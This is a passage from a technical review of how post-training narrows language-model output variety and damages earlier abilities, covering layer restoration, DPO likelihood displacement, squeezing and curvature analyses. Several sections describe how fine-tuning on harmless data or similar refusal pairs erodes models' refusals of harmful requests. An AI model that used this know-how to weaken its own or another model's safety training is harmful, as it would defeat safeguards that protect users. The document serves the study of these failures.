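To measure variety within one prompt, researchers sample several answers and compare them. Karouzos and colleagues, who followed Olmo 3 through its training stages, converted each of $K=16$ answers into an embedding $e_i$, a vector that represents its meaning, and averaged the distance over all pairs:

$$D(x)=1-\frac{2}{K(K-1)}\sum_{i<j}\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

$D$ is zero if all the embeddings point the same way. Variety across prompts is how much the answers to different prompts differ. A model with little of it might open almost every story in a small village, whatever the user asked for. Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026), in *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, cite a 2024 study by Kirk and others in which RLHF reduced both kinds of variety in summaries but made no meaningful difference in instruction following.

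Training can make a model's wording more varied while making its meaning less varied. On creative-writing prompts, the reasoning version of Olmo 3 (Think) scored 0.80 on an index of distinct phrases, compared with 0.23 for the base model, but the average distance in meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Counting only distinct phrases would have suggested that training made the model more varied.

### When fewer answers mean less ability

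Some loss of variety is harmless. If a base model answers a question correctly 8 times out of 16 and the tuned model does so every time, part of the lost variety was in wrong answers. Karouzos and colleagues therefore repeated their measurements on correct answers alone. Less than 10% of the drop in variety remained on HumanEval, a programming test, compared with 57% to 64% on maths tests and 83% on IFEval, which checks whether answers follow explicit instructions.

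The narrowing that remains reduces performance when a system makes several attempts at a problem. Majority voting, for example, samples many solutions and picks the most common answer, which helps little if all the samples are alike. Karouzos and colleagues compared two models that both solved about 49% of algebra problems. One was Think with its reasoning switched off, and the other had gone straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning on maths. The second model's correct answers were twice as varied as Think's, and it gained 15% from voting, compared with 7% for Think.

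Another measure is pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ attempts is correct. On HumanEval, Think scored higher than the non-reasoning version, Instruct, with one attempt (87.7% vs. 81.2%) but lower with 16 (95.7% vs. 98.2%). Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) describe a similar trade-off as common in reinforcement learning on checkable answers, where accuracy on one attempt improves but pass@k often gets worse and the model forgets older skills.

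### Returning layers to their pretrained weights

In *Not All Layers Need Tuning*, Zhang, Wang and Soh (2026) tested whether the narrowing comes from particular layers. They took the post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and copied the pretrained weights back into one block of consecutive layers, leaving the other layers unchanged. This is the component swapping described earlier, applied to whole layers, and requires no further training.

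A 32-layer model has about 500 possible blocks, too many to test on stories or poems. The team therefore chose the block with a cheap substitute task, which asks for a random digit or letter from a given range, such as an integer from 0 to 5. The model answers with a single token, so its next-token probabilities $p(v)$ give both scores without any sampling. Quality is the total probability of the valid answers $\mathcal V$, and variety is the entropy of the probabilities after rescaling them to add up to one:

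$$Q=\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}p(v),\qquad D=-\sum_{v\in\mathcal V}\tilde p(v)\log\tilde p(v),\qquad \tilde p(v)=\frac{p(v)}{Q}$$

A model that outputs "3" 90% of the time and each of the other five digits 2% of the time has perfect quality, but its entropy is only 0.49, compared with 1.79 if all six digits were equally likely.

Zhang and colleagues picked the block of layers with the most variety among those that kept at least 90% of the post-trained model's quality. Counting from zero, the chosen blocks were layers 12–17 in Llama, 12–27 in Qwen and 17–27 in Gemma. They then used the same block in each model for every other task.

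Variety in poems, stories and jokes rose by 42.5% on average, while quality, as scored by Gemini 2.5 Pro, fell by 2.1%. The figures for Qwen look unreliable because the results table lists the restored model's variety as exactly 0.190 for all three kinds of writing. Without Qwen, the average gain in variety is 39%.

The team also asked 40 questions with many correct answers, such as naming a US national park, and sampled 128 answers to each. In the table, precision is the share of answers that were correct, and coverage is the share of the listed correct answers that appeared at least once. For comparison, the team restored the same number of layers at the beginning or end of the network.

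| Layers restored | Llama: precision / coverage | Qwen: precision / coverage | Gemma: precision / coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 98.6% / 20.4% | 99.9% / 8.6% | 99.4% / 9.6% |
| Earliest | 97.0% / 20.1% | 97.4% / 7.9% | 99.2% / 9.4% |
| Latest | 90.1% / 27.4% | 69.5% / 20.6% | 95.1% / 23.0% |
| Chosen block | 96.8% / 46.1% | 97.8% / 22.6% | 97.8% / 30.7% |

Restoring the chosen block more than doubled coverage in all three models and lowered precision by about two points. The sampling method probably magnified the gain in coverage, because it discards any token less than a tenth as likely as the top one. A small rise in an answer's probability can therefore take it from never appearing to appearing regularly.

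The last test used 100 school maths problems for each model. With 64 attempts per problem, the share solved at least once rose from 66% to 95% in Llama, from 73% to 91% in Qwen and from 26% to 84% in Gemma. But the team had picked problems that the post-trained model got wrong when it always chose its most probable token. A different model of equal ability would probably do better on those problems too, because it makes different mistakes. Testing on a random set of problems would show how much of the gain remains without this selection.

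### What restoring the layers shows about cause

Restoring the earliest layers changed almost nothing, so the choice of block matters. Averaging all the weights of the pretrained and post-trained models raised coverage less than restoring the chosen block did, in every model. But the team didn't test random blocks on these questions. Llama has 27 possible blocks of six consecutive layers, and the table covers only three of them. The team found the chosen block through a search, so its lead could be luck, but they ran that search on a different task, which makes luck less likely.

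The control for Qwen has a more basic problem because, as described, it covers the same layers as the chosen block. Qwen2.5-7B has 28 layers, numbered 0 to 27, so the chosen block (layers 12–27) is the last 16. The bottom two rows of the table should therefore describe the same model, but its precision is 69.5% in one and 97.8% in the other. Either the block or the control isn't what the paper describes, so only Llama and Gemma offer usable evidence about where the effect occurs.

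In those two models, the result is causal evidence that weight changes in the chosen layers contribute to the narrowing. The evidence is weaker for poor calibration, where the neurons thought to control confidence had hardly changed. The narrowing may not be confined to the chosen layers, since restoring Gemma's last layers also more than doubled coverage, though it reduced precision more. The results don't include the pretrained models' scores, so we can't calculate what share of the lost variety was recovered.

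The early layers are also a weak control if post-training barely changed them, since restoring them would then have little effect on any ability. A fairer test would compare blocks whose weights had changed by similar amounts. It would also help to run the reverse experiment and put the tuned versions of layers 12–17 into the pretrained Llama. If that made the model less varied, those layers alone would be enough to cause some of the narrowing.

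Prompting alone can recover some of the missing variety. When Zhang and colleagues asked the post-trained models for four answers at a time, with a probability for each, Qwen's coverage rose to 24.8%, slightly above the 22.6% from restoring layers. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) found that five instruction-tuned models were much more certain of the next token when writing as the assistant than in the user's turns. Both results suggest post-training suppresses alternatives in particular contexts rather than erasing them.

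One other study, *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026), measured the entropy at each layer of maths models before and after reinforcement learning, but without intervening on the layers. In the base version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy dropped below 2.5 by layer 10, while in the trained version it stayed above 5 until layers 15 to 20. Reinforcement learning thus seems to make the model settle on a token in a later layer, but we can infer little from this about how much whole answers differ from each other.

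### Which training stage narrows the output?

Even if we know which layers make a model less varied, we can't tell when they changed, because SFT, preference fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can all change the same layers. Karouzos and colleagues studied the timing but didn't look at layers. They measured variety after each training stage in three versions of Olmo 3 7B and averaged the results over 15 tasks.

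Think lost 62% of the base model's variety in SFT and another 4% in DPO, then regained 4% in reinforcement learning. Instruct lost 38% in SFT, another 23% in DPO and another 5% in reinforcement learning. Both ended with little more than a third of the original variety. A third line, RL-Zero, skipped SFT and DPO and kept 93% of it, but solved only 50% to 61% of school maths problems, compared with 93% for Think.

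The team attributes the difference between Think and Instruct mainly to their data. Think's SFT examples came from only two models, while Instruct's came from a wider range of sources. This could also explain why DPO removed so little variety from Think, which had little left after SFT. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the SFT data, because Instruct's SFT started from Think's SFT model and the two versions also used different preference data.

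The same experiment also rules out Think's long reasoning before each answer as the cause of its low variety. When the team made Think answer directly, its accuracy fell on hard tasks but its variety didn't recover.

All three versions belong to one model family, and evidence from other families is more limited. In a test with 200 questions, Liu found that DPO reduced Zephyr's average entropy per token by 34%. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that SFT on more examples reduced variety further in Llama and Qwen models. Larger models were more varied than smaller ones before post-training but less varied afterward, perhaps because they fit the training data more closely.

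Nobody has yet combined the two kinds of experiment. Olmo 3's developers released the model after each training stage, so researchers could replace layers in the post-DPO model with the same layers from just before DPO. If replacing certain layers made the outputs more varied again, researchers would know that those layers were responsible for the variety lost during DPO.

### Losing the ability to take another view

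A model that gives one view by default may still be able to argue for another when asked. Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) found in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* that training towards one view can also weaken this ability, which they call in-context steerability. Their questions posed everyday decisions between two actions, each expressing one side of a cultural value, such as individualism or collectivism. They trained separate copies of each model towards each side of six values, using SFT on GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini, and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

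With all three methods, the models increasingly chose the trained side by default, even on topics left out of training. They also became worse at following explicit instructions to answer from the other side. More training steps made this worse, as did a weaker penalty for drifting from the base model in RLHF and DPO.

To find out why, the team described one side to the models and asked which action matched it. The models' ability to do this declined at about the same rate, and on most questions where steering failed, the model also failed to recognise the matching action. Dierking and colleagues conclude that the models mostly can't identify the other view, and only occasionally identify it but refuse to give it.

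The recognition test can't fully separate these explanations because it shows the same two actions as the steering test, with similar wording. A model that has learned to pick the trained side regardless of the question will fail both tests, even if it still represents the difference between the two views internally. A linear probe on its activations could check whether it does. Some models that no longer chose the other side's action could still argue for it in their own words, which suggests that their knowledge of it survived for a while. Further training weakened this ability too.

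Steerability had dropped to nearly zero in the fully trained Llama models, but a small amount of SFT on recognition questions raised it above 90% on new questions, while the models mostly kept their trained default. This quick recovery suggests that steerability was suppressed rather than erased, with the usual caveat about relearning tests. The team didn't look for the layers involved. Restoring blocks of layers in these models would show whether steerability and variety are lost in the same layers.

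### When fine-tuning widens the output

Fine-tuning can also make a model more varied. Skobelev and colleagues measured variety by how often two independent answers to the same question match. If $p(a)$ is the share of people who give answer $a$ and $q(a)$ is the model's probability of giving it, then

$$C(p)=\sum_a p(a)^2,\qquad R=\frac{C(q)}{C(p)}.$$

If people split evenly between two answers and the model gives one of them 90% of the time, then $C(p)=0.5$, $C(q)=0.82$ and $R=1.64$. $R$ is above 1 when the model is less varied than people and below 1 when it is more varied.

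The team used SFT to train four small instruction-tuned models on answers to three large opinion surveys. Before training, three of the models had median values of $R$ between 1.6 and 2.9. After about 3,000 examples, all four were within 10% of 1 on every survey. Small datasets sometimes moved $R$ further from the human level at first. In Qwen3.5-2B, which had started closest to that level, $R$ rose to 2.2 on one survey before coming back down. On programming problems, two models started more varied than human programmers and two less varied, and SFT moved all four towards the human level.

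SFT can do this because its loss measures how badly the model predicts the training answers. As *Understanding and Exploiting Anisotropy in Post-Training* (2026) sets out, minimising that loss is the same as minimising $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)$, which heavily penalises a model for giving almost no probability to an answer that the data contain. Skobelev and colleagues prove that this distance also limits the error in variety:

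$$|C(p)-C(q)|\le\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

SFT therefore moves a model towards the variety of its training data, whether that is high or low. Survey answers record the disagreements of thousands of people, while the examples for Think came from two models. Karouzos and colleagues found that SFT on the two models' answers left 38% of the base model's variety, and that further SFT on broader data raised it to 62%.

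Preference fine-tuning can also increase variety if developers choose the pairs for that purpose. In *Diverse Preference Optimization*, Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025) kept the DPO loss but trained the model to prefer rare, high-quality answers over common, low-quality ones. Before this training, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct used the name "Astrid" more than 10% of the time when asked to invent a person. Afterward, its names, birthplaces and jobs were up to 30% more varied than the original model's, and up to 46% more varied than after ordinary DPO on fresh answers.

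Ordinary DPO narrowed the output more when the model kept generating new answers during training than when it learned from a fixed set. As the model's answers become more alike, so do the training pairs built from them. This on-policy training protected older abilities in the experiments described earlier, but it doesn't necessarily protect variety.

### Why the objective can favour narrow output

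The RLHF objective can favour narrow output whichever layers store the change. Its exact solution $\pi^*$ reweights the reference model's answers by reward, so for two answers $A$ and $B$,

$$\frac{\pi^*(A\mid x)}{\pi^*(B\mid x)}=\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(A\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(B\mid x)}\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,A)-r(x,B)}{\beta}\right).$$

Suppose the reference model gives $A$ and $B$ equally often and 70% of people prefer $A$. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the reward gap is $\log(0.7/0.3)\approx0.85$. With $\beta=0.1$, the value Lanchantin and colleagues used, the odds of $A$ over $B$ become $(0.7/0.3)^{10}$, or about 4,800 to 1. This is the preference collapse that Xiao and colleagues blame for overconfidence. With $\beta=1$, the model would keep the 70–30 split, but it would also change less in the ways developers want.

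If the rewards are equal, the exponential is 1, so if the reference model gave one correct answer 90 times as often as another, that answer remains 90 times as likely. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that common settings, such as a weak penalty or equal rewards for all correct answers, therefore tend to make a narrow distribution the target of training.

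Some researchers blame the direction of the KL divergence instead. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) argues that the usual direction makes a model concentrate on a few good answers and that the opposite one would make it cover them all. But the objective can also be written as

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\beta\log Z-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*),$$

as *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) shows. The first term on the right is constant, so the best possible model is $\pi^*$ itself. The opposite direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi^*\,\|\,\pi)$, also reaches zero only at $\pi^*$. The choice can matter for a model that can't match the target exactly, but it can't widen a target that is narrow to begin with. Conversely, the right reward can make the target broad, and the same paper constructs one that recovers a distribution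 with two separate peaks.

*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that $\pi^*$ gives every answer some probability if the reference model does, and presents this as preventing mode collapse. This guarantees little in practice, since someone who samples 16 answers will almost never see one that appears once in 4,800 tries. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) argues that maximising the average reward creates the pressure towards less varied answers, and that the KL penalty only counteracts it.

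These arguments describe the optimum of training, and a real run may stop before reaching it. RL-Zero kept 93% of its variety even though it was trained without a KL penalty.

The formula for $\pi^*$ contains only probabilities and rewards, so it can't predict which weights will change. The objective could push a model towards one answer, with changes in layers 12–17 causing most of the drop in the other answers' probability. Restoring those layers would then bring back variety without removing the cause, so further training on the same objective would probably narrow the output again.

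Freezing layers 12–17 of Llama during preference fine-tuning would show how much the loss of variety depends on changing those layers. If the output still lost as much variety, changes in other layers could produce the same effect, much as Llama learned to refuse harmful requests whichever quarter of its attention heads was trained.

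## Why do some components take more damage than others?

Preference fine-tuning can change two attention heads by the same amount, but only one of the changes may harm an old ability. The damage depends on the size and direction of the change and on how sensitive the ability is to it. Researchers disagree about which of these matters most. The best tests come from a related problem, in which models that refuse harmful requests stop doing so after supervised fine-tuning on harmless data.

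### Splitting the damage by component

Let $L_{\text{old}}$ be the loss on an old ability such as translation, and let $\Delta\theta_c$ be the change that training makes to the weights of component $c$. For small changes, the old loss rises by about

$$\Delta L_{\text{old}}\approx\underbrace{\sum_c g_c\cdot\Delta\theta_c}_{\text{gradient term}}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\sum_c\sum_{c'}\Delta\theta_c^{\top}H_{cc'}\,\Delta\theta_{c'}}_{\text{curvature term}}$$

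Here $g_c$ is the gradient of the old loss with respect to that component's weights, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The matrix $H_{cc'}$ contains the loss's second derivatives, which describe how the gradient changes as the weights move.

The gradient term measures whether the update goes uphill or downhill on the old loss. With plain gradient descent and a step size of $\eta$, the update is $-\eta\,p_c$, where $p_c$ is the gradient of the preference loss. The component then contributes

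$$-\eta\,g_c\cdot p_c=-\eta\,\lVert g_c\rVert\,\lVert p_c\rVert\cos\varphi_c$$

where $\varphi_c$ is the angle between the two gradients. A negative cosine is the gradient conflict in Cai and colleagues' score for attention heads. Suppose that the step size is 0.1 and that two heads both have a preference gradient of length 1 and a cosine of −0.5. If the old-task gradient has length 2 in one head, that head adds $0.1\times2\times1\times0.5=0.1$ to the old loss. If it has length 0.2 in the other, that head adds only 0.01. The conflict is equally sharp in both, but the old ability depends much less on the other head.

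The curvature term measures how fast the loss climbs as the weights leave their current values. It matters most near a minimum of the old loss, where the gradient term vanishes. For a single component it equals $\tfrac12 h\lVert\Delta\theta_c\rVert^2$, where $h$ is the curvature along the direction of the update. An update of length 0.1 raises the loss by 0.05 where the curvature is 10, but by only 0.005 where it is 1. Moving the same distance in the opposite direction would raise the loss just as much, so this kind of damage can occur even when the two objectives don't conflict.

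Pretraining lowers a language model's average loss over all kinds of text. The gradients for separate abilities can be large and still cancel out in that average, so the model isn't necessarily near a minimum of the loss for each ability. For example, the gradient of the translation loss may be far from zero when preference fine-tuning starts.

The double sum also means that we can't always assign each component its own share of the damage. Suppose two heads each have a curvature of 1 and move by 0.1. Moving either head alone would cause 0.005 of damage. If the second derivative that links them is 0.9, moving both causes 0.019. If it is −0.9, moving both causes 0.001, because each change compensates for the other. This could be why the damage in Cai and colleagues' experiments depended on which heads they trained together.

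In real training, Adam moves each weight by roughly the learning rate, so a component with a tiny preference gradient can move almost as far as one with a large gradient. The length of $p_c$ is therefore a poor guide to how much a component will change.

### Why the preferred answer can become less likely

To apply this to DPO, we need its gradient. Let $M$ be the margin, which is the quantity inside $\sigma$ in the DPO loss. The derivative of $-\log\sigma(M)$ is $-\sigma(-M)$, and the reference model's probabilities stay fixed, so the gradient for one pair of answers is

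$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big]$$

where $y_w$ is the preferred answer and $y_l$ the rejected one. The factor $\sigma(-M)$ starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, so pairs that the model already separates well have little influence.

Write $a_w$ and $a_l$ for the two gradients in the brackets. A small step changes the preferred answer's log-probability by about

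$$\eta\,\beta\,\sigma(-M)\,\big(\lVert a_w\rVert^2-a_w\cdot a_l\big).$$

Raising the preferred answer adds $\lVert a_w\rVert^2$ to its log-probability, and lowering the rejected one subtracts $a_w\cdot a_l$ from it. If $a_w$ has length 1, $a_l$ has length 2 and their cosine is 0.8, then $a_w\cdot a_l=1.6$. The preferred answer's log-probability falls by 0.6 units and the rejected answer's by 2.4. The gap between them grows by 1.8, so the loss falls even though both answers have become less likely.

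This happens only when the two answers' gradients point in similar directions and the rejected answer's gradient is longer. Similar answers tend to have similar gradients, and a rejected answer's gradient is often longer if the answer has more words or was unlikely to begin with.

DPO doesn't inevitably make preferred answers less likely, although according to *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, one line of research concludes that it does. The argument equates the average change in the preferred answers' log-probability with $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, which can't be positive. This would hold if the preferred answers were a typical sample of the reference model's own answers, but people or reward models select them, and many come from other models.

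### Likelihood displacement

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) uses the term "likelihood displacement" for a fall in the preferred answer's probability, and shows that it can occur even when a model trains on a single prompt with one-word answers. The researchers used SFT to teach three models the preferred answer, then ran DPO on one prompt that gave a statement and asked whether the model agreed. The table gives the largest fall in the preferred answer's probability during training, averaged over ten runs with different prompts.

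| Model | Preferred / rejected | Probability of preferred answer | Answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | No / Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | Mainly forms of "No" and "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No / Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | "no", "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | Yes / No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "Yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure / Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | "sure", "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

Moving probability from "Yes" to "yes" is harmless, but moving it from "No" to "Yes" reverses the answer. Such reversals tended to happen when the preferred and rejected words had similar meanings.

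Razin and colleagues explain this through the model's unembedding matrix, which contains one vector $W_z$ for each token $z$. A token's logit is the product of its vector and the final hidden state. When the preferred and rejected responses are single tokens, $y_w$ and $y_l$, training pushes the hidden state along $W_{y_w}-W_{y_l}$, which raises the logit of every token whose vector points that way. As a simplified example, suppose the vectors for "Yes", "No" and "Never" lie at +1, −1 and −2 on a single axis. Training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" pushes the hidden state by $-1-(-2)=+1$, towards "Yes". The logit of "Never" falls most, as intended, but the logit of "No" also falls while that of "Yes" rises.

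For longer answers, the team derived a score from the final hidden states $h$ at each token:

$$\mathrm{CHES}=\Big\langle\sum_k h_k^{w},\;\sum_{k'}h_{k'}^{l}\Big\rangle-\Big\lVert\sum_k h_k^{w}\Big\rVert^2$$

CHES stands for centred hidden embedding similarity. It has the same form as $a_w\cdot a_l-\lVert a_w\rVert^2$, with hidden states in place of gradients, so the preferred answer should become less likely when the score is high.

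To test the score, Razin and colleagues ranked the pairs in a public preference dataset and trained models on sets of 512 pairs from five points in the ranking. The preferred answers lost more probability in sets with higher scores, and became more likely in the set with the lowest scores. Two other measures of similarity, including the number of edits needed to turn one answer into the other, didn't predict these changes.

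The score may work partly because it reflects the length of the rejected answer. In Llama, more than 99% of the products between hidden states were positive, so a longer rejected answer adds more positive terms to the score. High-scoring pairs often had longer rejected answers. Ranking the pairs by length alone would be a useful baseline.

The team then used DPO to try to make two chat models refuse more harmful requests, but refusal rates fell from 74.4% to 33.4% in Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% in Gemma-2B-IT. The models had written both answers in each pair, and for more than 70% of the prompts both were refusals. Lowering the probability of one refusal also lowered the other's, and compliant answers became more likely. When the team kept only the pairs with the lowest length-adjusted scores, the refusal rate rose. On-policy answers therefore don't protect a model if the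 two answers in each pair are too similar.

The model loses this behaviour during preference fine-tuning itself, but the analysis doesn't show which component lost it. Razin and colleagues treat each final hidden state as freely adjustable in training, so their theory leaves out the layers that produce it.

### The squeezing effect

*Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning* (Ren and Sutherland, 2024) describes another unintended shift in probability, called the squeezing effect. When training lowers the probability of an already unlikely answer, most of the lost probability moves to the answer that was already most likely.

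Pushing down an unlikely token can shift probability to the most likely one, because of how a model turns logits into probabilities. Suppose four possible next tokens have probabilities of 70%, 20%, 9% and 1%, and a step of size 1 pushes down the last one. The step lowers that token's logit by 0.99 and raises each of the others by its own probability, so the top token's logit rises by 0.7 and the next one's by 0.2. The new probabilities are 80.3%, 13.9%, 5.6% and 0.2%. The rejected token lost less than one percentage point, but the top token gained about ten, mostly from the two middle tokens, which had not been rejected.

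This example leaves out the push towards the preferred answer. At the first token where two answers to the same prompt differ, the pushes from the preferred and rejected answers largely cancel, leaving only a rise in the preferred token's logit and a fall in the rejected token's. Squeezing can occur only at later tokens, where the preceding text differs between the two answers, so it can't explain Razin and colleagues' one-token results, which depend on similarities between the tokens' vectors.

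Ren and Sutherland tested the effect on Pythia and Qwen1.5 models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, using 5,000 examples from each of two preference datasets. During DPO, the original answers, rephrasings of them and unrelated text all became less likely. To see where the probability went, they added up the log-probabilities of the model's most probable token at each position of the preferred answer. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight passes through the data. For comparison, SFT had raised the log-probability of the preferred answers from −130 to −90.

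The tokens with rising probability show that the model became much more certain of its first choice, which fits the loss of variety after preference fine-tuning. They don't form an answer that the model would write, because the model predicts each one from the preceding text of the preferred answer. Eight passes is a lot of training for DPO, so the effect may be weaker in ordinary use.

An experiment by Ren and Sutherland supports this explanation. They first ran SFT on both the preferred and the rejected answers, so the rejected ones were no longer unlikely when DPO began. Other answers then lost probability more slowly. With ChatGPT as the judge, this model's answers beat the ordinary model's 69% of the time after four passes of DPO. With Claude as the judge, they won 60% of the time.

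*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) also finds squeezing in models that process images and text, and traces it to rejected answers that the model could already tell apart easily. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) extends the analysis to GRPO, which also lowers the probability of some sampled answers, and proposes a score for finding harmful tokens before each update.

*Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) connects squeezing to curvature. It proves that, in a simplified model where only the output layer learns, pushing an answer down makes the prediction error grow fastest in the directions with the highest curvature. The proposed remedy computes each gradient after slightly shifting the output layer's weights. In GPT-2 and Pythia-2.8B, this made preferred answers more likely and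 stopped the most confident answers from gaining probability. These results don't show that the output layer stores the damage, because shifting its weights also changes the gradients that earlier layers receive.

### From outputs to components

Like Razin and colleagues, Ren and Sutherland don't identify a component. They locate the squeezing effect in the softmax, the final step that turns logits into probabilities, and it would occur in any model with such a step. Their equations do suggest how one could look for components, though. The effect of training on prompt $x_u$ on the model's answer to another prompt $x_o$ depends on the matrix

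$$K(x_o,x_u)=\sum_c\big(\nabla_{\theta_c}z(x_o)\big)\big(\nabla_{\theta_c}z(x_u)\big)^{\top}$$

where $z$ stands for the logits. Ren and Sutherland use the whole matrix as a measure of similarity between prompts, but it is a sum over weights, so one can divide it by component as shown here. If $x_u$ comes from the preference data and $x_o$ asks for a translation, a component contributes only if its weights affect the logits on both prompts. Large contributions would show where preference training is most likely to affect translation. Whether the effect is harmful also depends on the direction of the push.

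### Four explanations

Researchers have proposed four main explanations for uneven damage.

| Explanation | Cause of the damage | Where it should be greatest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient conflict | The update goes uphill on the old loss | In components where both gradients are long and point in opposing directions |
| Shared features | The old ability and the new behaviour use the same features | In components that produce or read those features |
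| Sensitivity without conflict | The old loss curves sharply, so even a small move is costly | In components with high curvature along the update |
| Accumulated drift | Many small changes add up, some of them random | Spread widely, roughly in line with how far the weights have moved |

These explanations can all be partly true. If the old ability doesn't use a component at all, its gradient and curvature there are both zero, so some sharing is necessary for a conflict or for sensitivity. But sharing can also help the old ability, as when SFT on arithmetic made Llama-7B better at keeping track of objects, largely through heads the model already used for that task.

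Shared features are the explanation with the least direct evidence. Chen and colleagues found many neurons that DPO changed for both safety and helpfulness, but their test mainly measured the choice between refusing and complying. *When Safety Routing Breaks* cites a 2025 study in which Giordani argues that narrow fine-tuning damages safety when it disturbs internal dimensions that the narrow task and safety share.

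### Does avoiding conflict prevent the damage?

Gradient conflict does not seem to be the whole explanation, because SFT on harmless examples that conflicted little with safety still weakened refusal in the comparison from *When Safety Routing Breaks* described earlier. That was one of six comparisons, which covered three versions of Llama-3.1-8B and two published ways of ranking examples by conflict.

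Five of the six models gave fewer harmful answers after training on low-conflict examples than after training on random ones, by 9 to 29 percentage points. The sixth gave more, by 7 points. But after low-conflict training, all six still answered more than half of the harmful requests, compared with 6% or less before it.

The paper's introduction says that this rules out conflict as the primary cause, which is too strong. A 29-point difference is about a third of the damage in that comparison. Even the examples with the least conflict may conflict somewhat. Each example gets a single score, which could hide a strong conflict in a few heads if the gradients agree elsewhere. The team also ranked the examples before training, and gradients change as the weights change.

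### How a harmless update turns harmful

Springer, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse*, show why a conflict measured at the start can miss later damage. They assume that the model starts at an optimum for safety, so the gradient term is zero and only curvature matters. They also assume that safety is sensitive to just a few directions in weight space and that the first update avoids them. If $g$ is now the gradient of the new task's loss and $\nabla g$ its matrix of second derivatives, the weights after a short training time $t$ have moved by

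$$\theta(t)-\theta(0)\approx-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}\,(\nabla g)\,g.$$

The first part can be perpendicular to every sensitive direction while the second part isn't. An example with two weights shows how this happens. Let safety depend only on weight $s$, with a loss of $\tfrac12\lambda s^2$, and let the new task's loss be $-u+k\,u\,s$. At the starting point $u=s=0$, the new task's gradient affects only $u$, so the first step is harmless. But once $u$ has grown to about $t$, the gradient for $s$ is about $kt$, and training starts to move $s$ as well. By time $t$, $s$ has moved to about $-kt^2/2$, and the safety loss is

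$$\frac{\lambda}{2}\left(\frac{kt^2}{2}\right)^2=\frac{\lambda k^2t^4}{8}.$$

Doubling the training time multiplies this loss by 16. Springer and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, damage early in training grows at least roughly as fast as the fourth power of training time. A defence that removes the harmful part of the update only once, at the start, would therefore fail later. In practice, the first update will usually overlap slightly with the sensitive directions, and that overlap causes most of the damage until the bending causes as much.

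The experiments test only parts of this theory. The team estimated curvature with the Fisher information matrix $F$, which averages products of log-probability gradients. If the model is at the assumed optimum, $F$ equals the curvature of the safety loss. In the MLPs, a few directions accounted for most of the estimated curvature. This pattern was similar from layer to layer, so it doesn't identify particular layers as fragile.

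They then calculated $\Delta W^{\top}F\,\Delta W$ for each part of two small models after SFT on seven datasets. This score is the part's curvature term, up to a factor of one half. When they trained all the weights, the score separated the more harmful datasets from the harmless ones, with one exception, but the separation wasn't clear with LoRA. Calculating the score requires the finished model's weights, so it can't be used to predict damage before training. Measuring how the new task's curvature bends the path required too much computation, so the main mechanism and the fourth-power law remain untested in language models.

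The paper also says that all fine-tuning made the models more harmful, but its results table includes two exceptions. Llama-3.2-3B scored 1.11 on a five-point harmfulness scale before training and 1.10 after LoRA training on either of two harmless datasets. Training all the weights on harmless data raised the score to between 1.38 and 1.77. The damage is less inevitable than the theory suggests, at least with LoRA.

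### Is safety sharp or flat?

Both studies find that safety is sensitive mainly to a few directions. Springer and colleagues' theory requires the curvature to be high in an aligned model, but *When Safety Routing Breaks* reports that alignment lowered it about 100-fold in most layers. After harmless fine-tuning, it fell further in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in the output matrix of the last layer's MLP. The curvature for science questions rose only 1.2-fold in that matrix. The team concludes that the model still represents harmful requests but that its late layers no longer turn this representation into a refusal.

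The curvature may be low partly because the safety training worked. It is measured from gradients of the log-probability of a refusal, which are small when the model is almost certain to refuse. These gradients grow once fine-tuning makes refusals unlikely, so some of the later rise in curvature could be a result of the damage rather than its cause. This doesn't explain why the rise occurred only in the last layers, so that pattern is better evidence of where the damage occurred. But if sensitivity explained the damage, curvature would have to be high beforehand, and by this measure it wasn't high in the aligned model.

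Inserting the aligned model's final-layer activation into the damaged model closed 96.9% of the gap between refusal and compliance, but this is weak evidence of where the damage was. As with Chaudhury's patches, a patch at the last layer should recover nearly everything wherever the damage was. The smaller recovery from earlier patches is more informative, because it suggests that the damaged model's later layers still favoured compliance when they received the aligned model's activations. Swapping the weights of the late layers would test this directly.

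### What longer training adds

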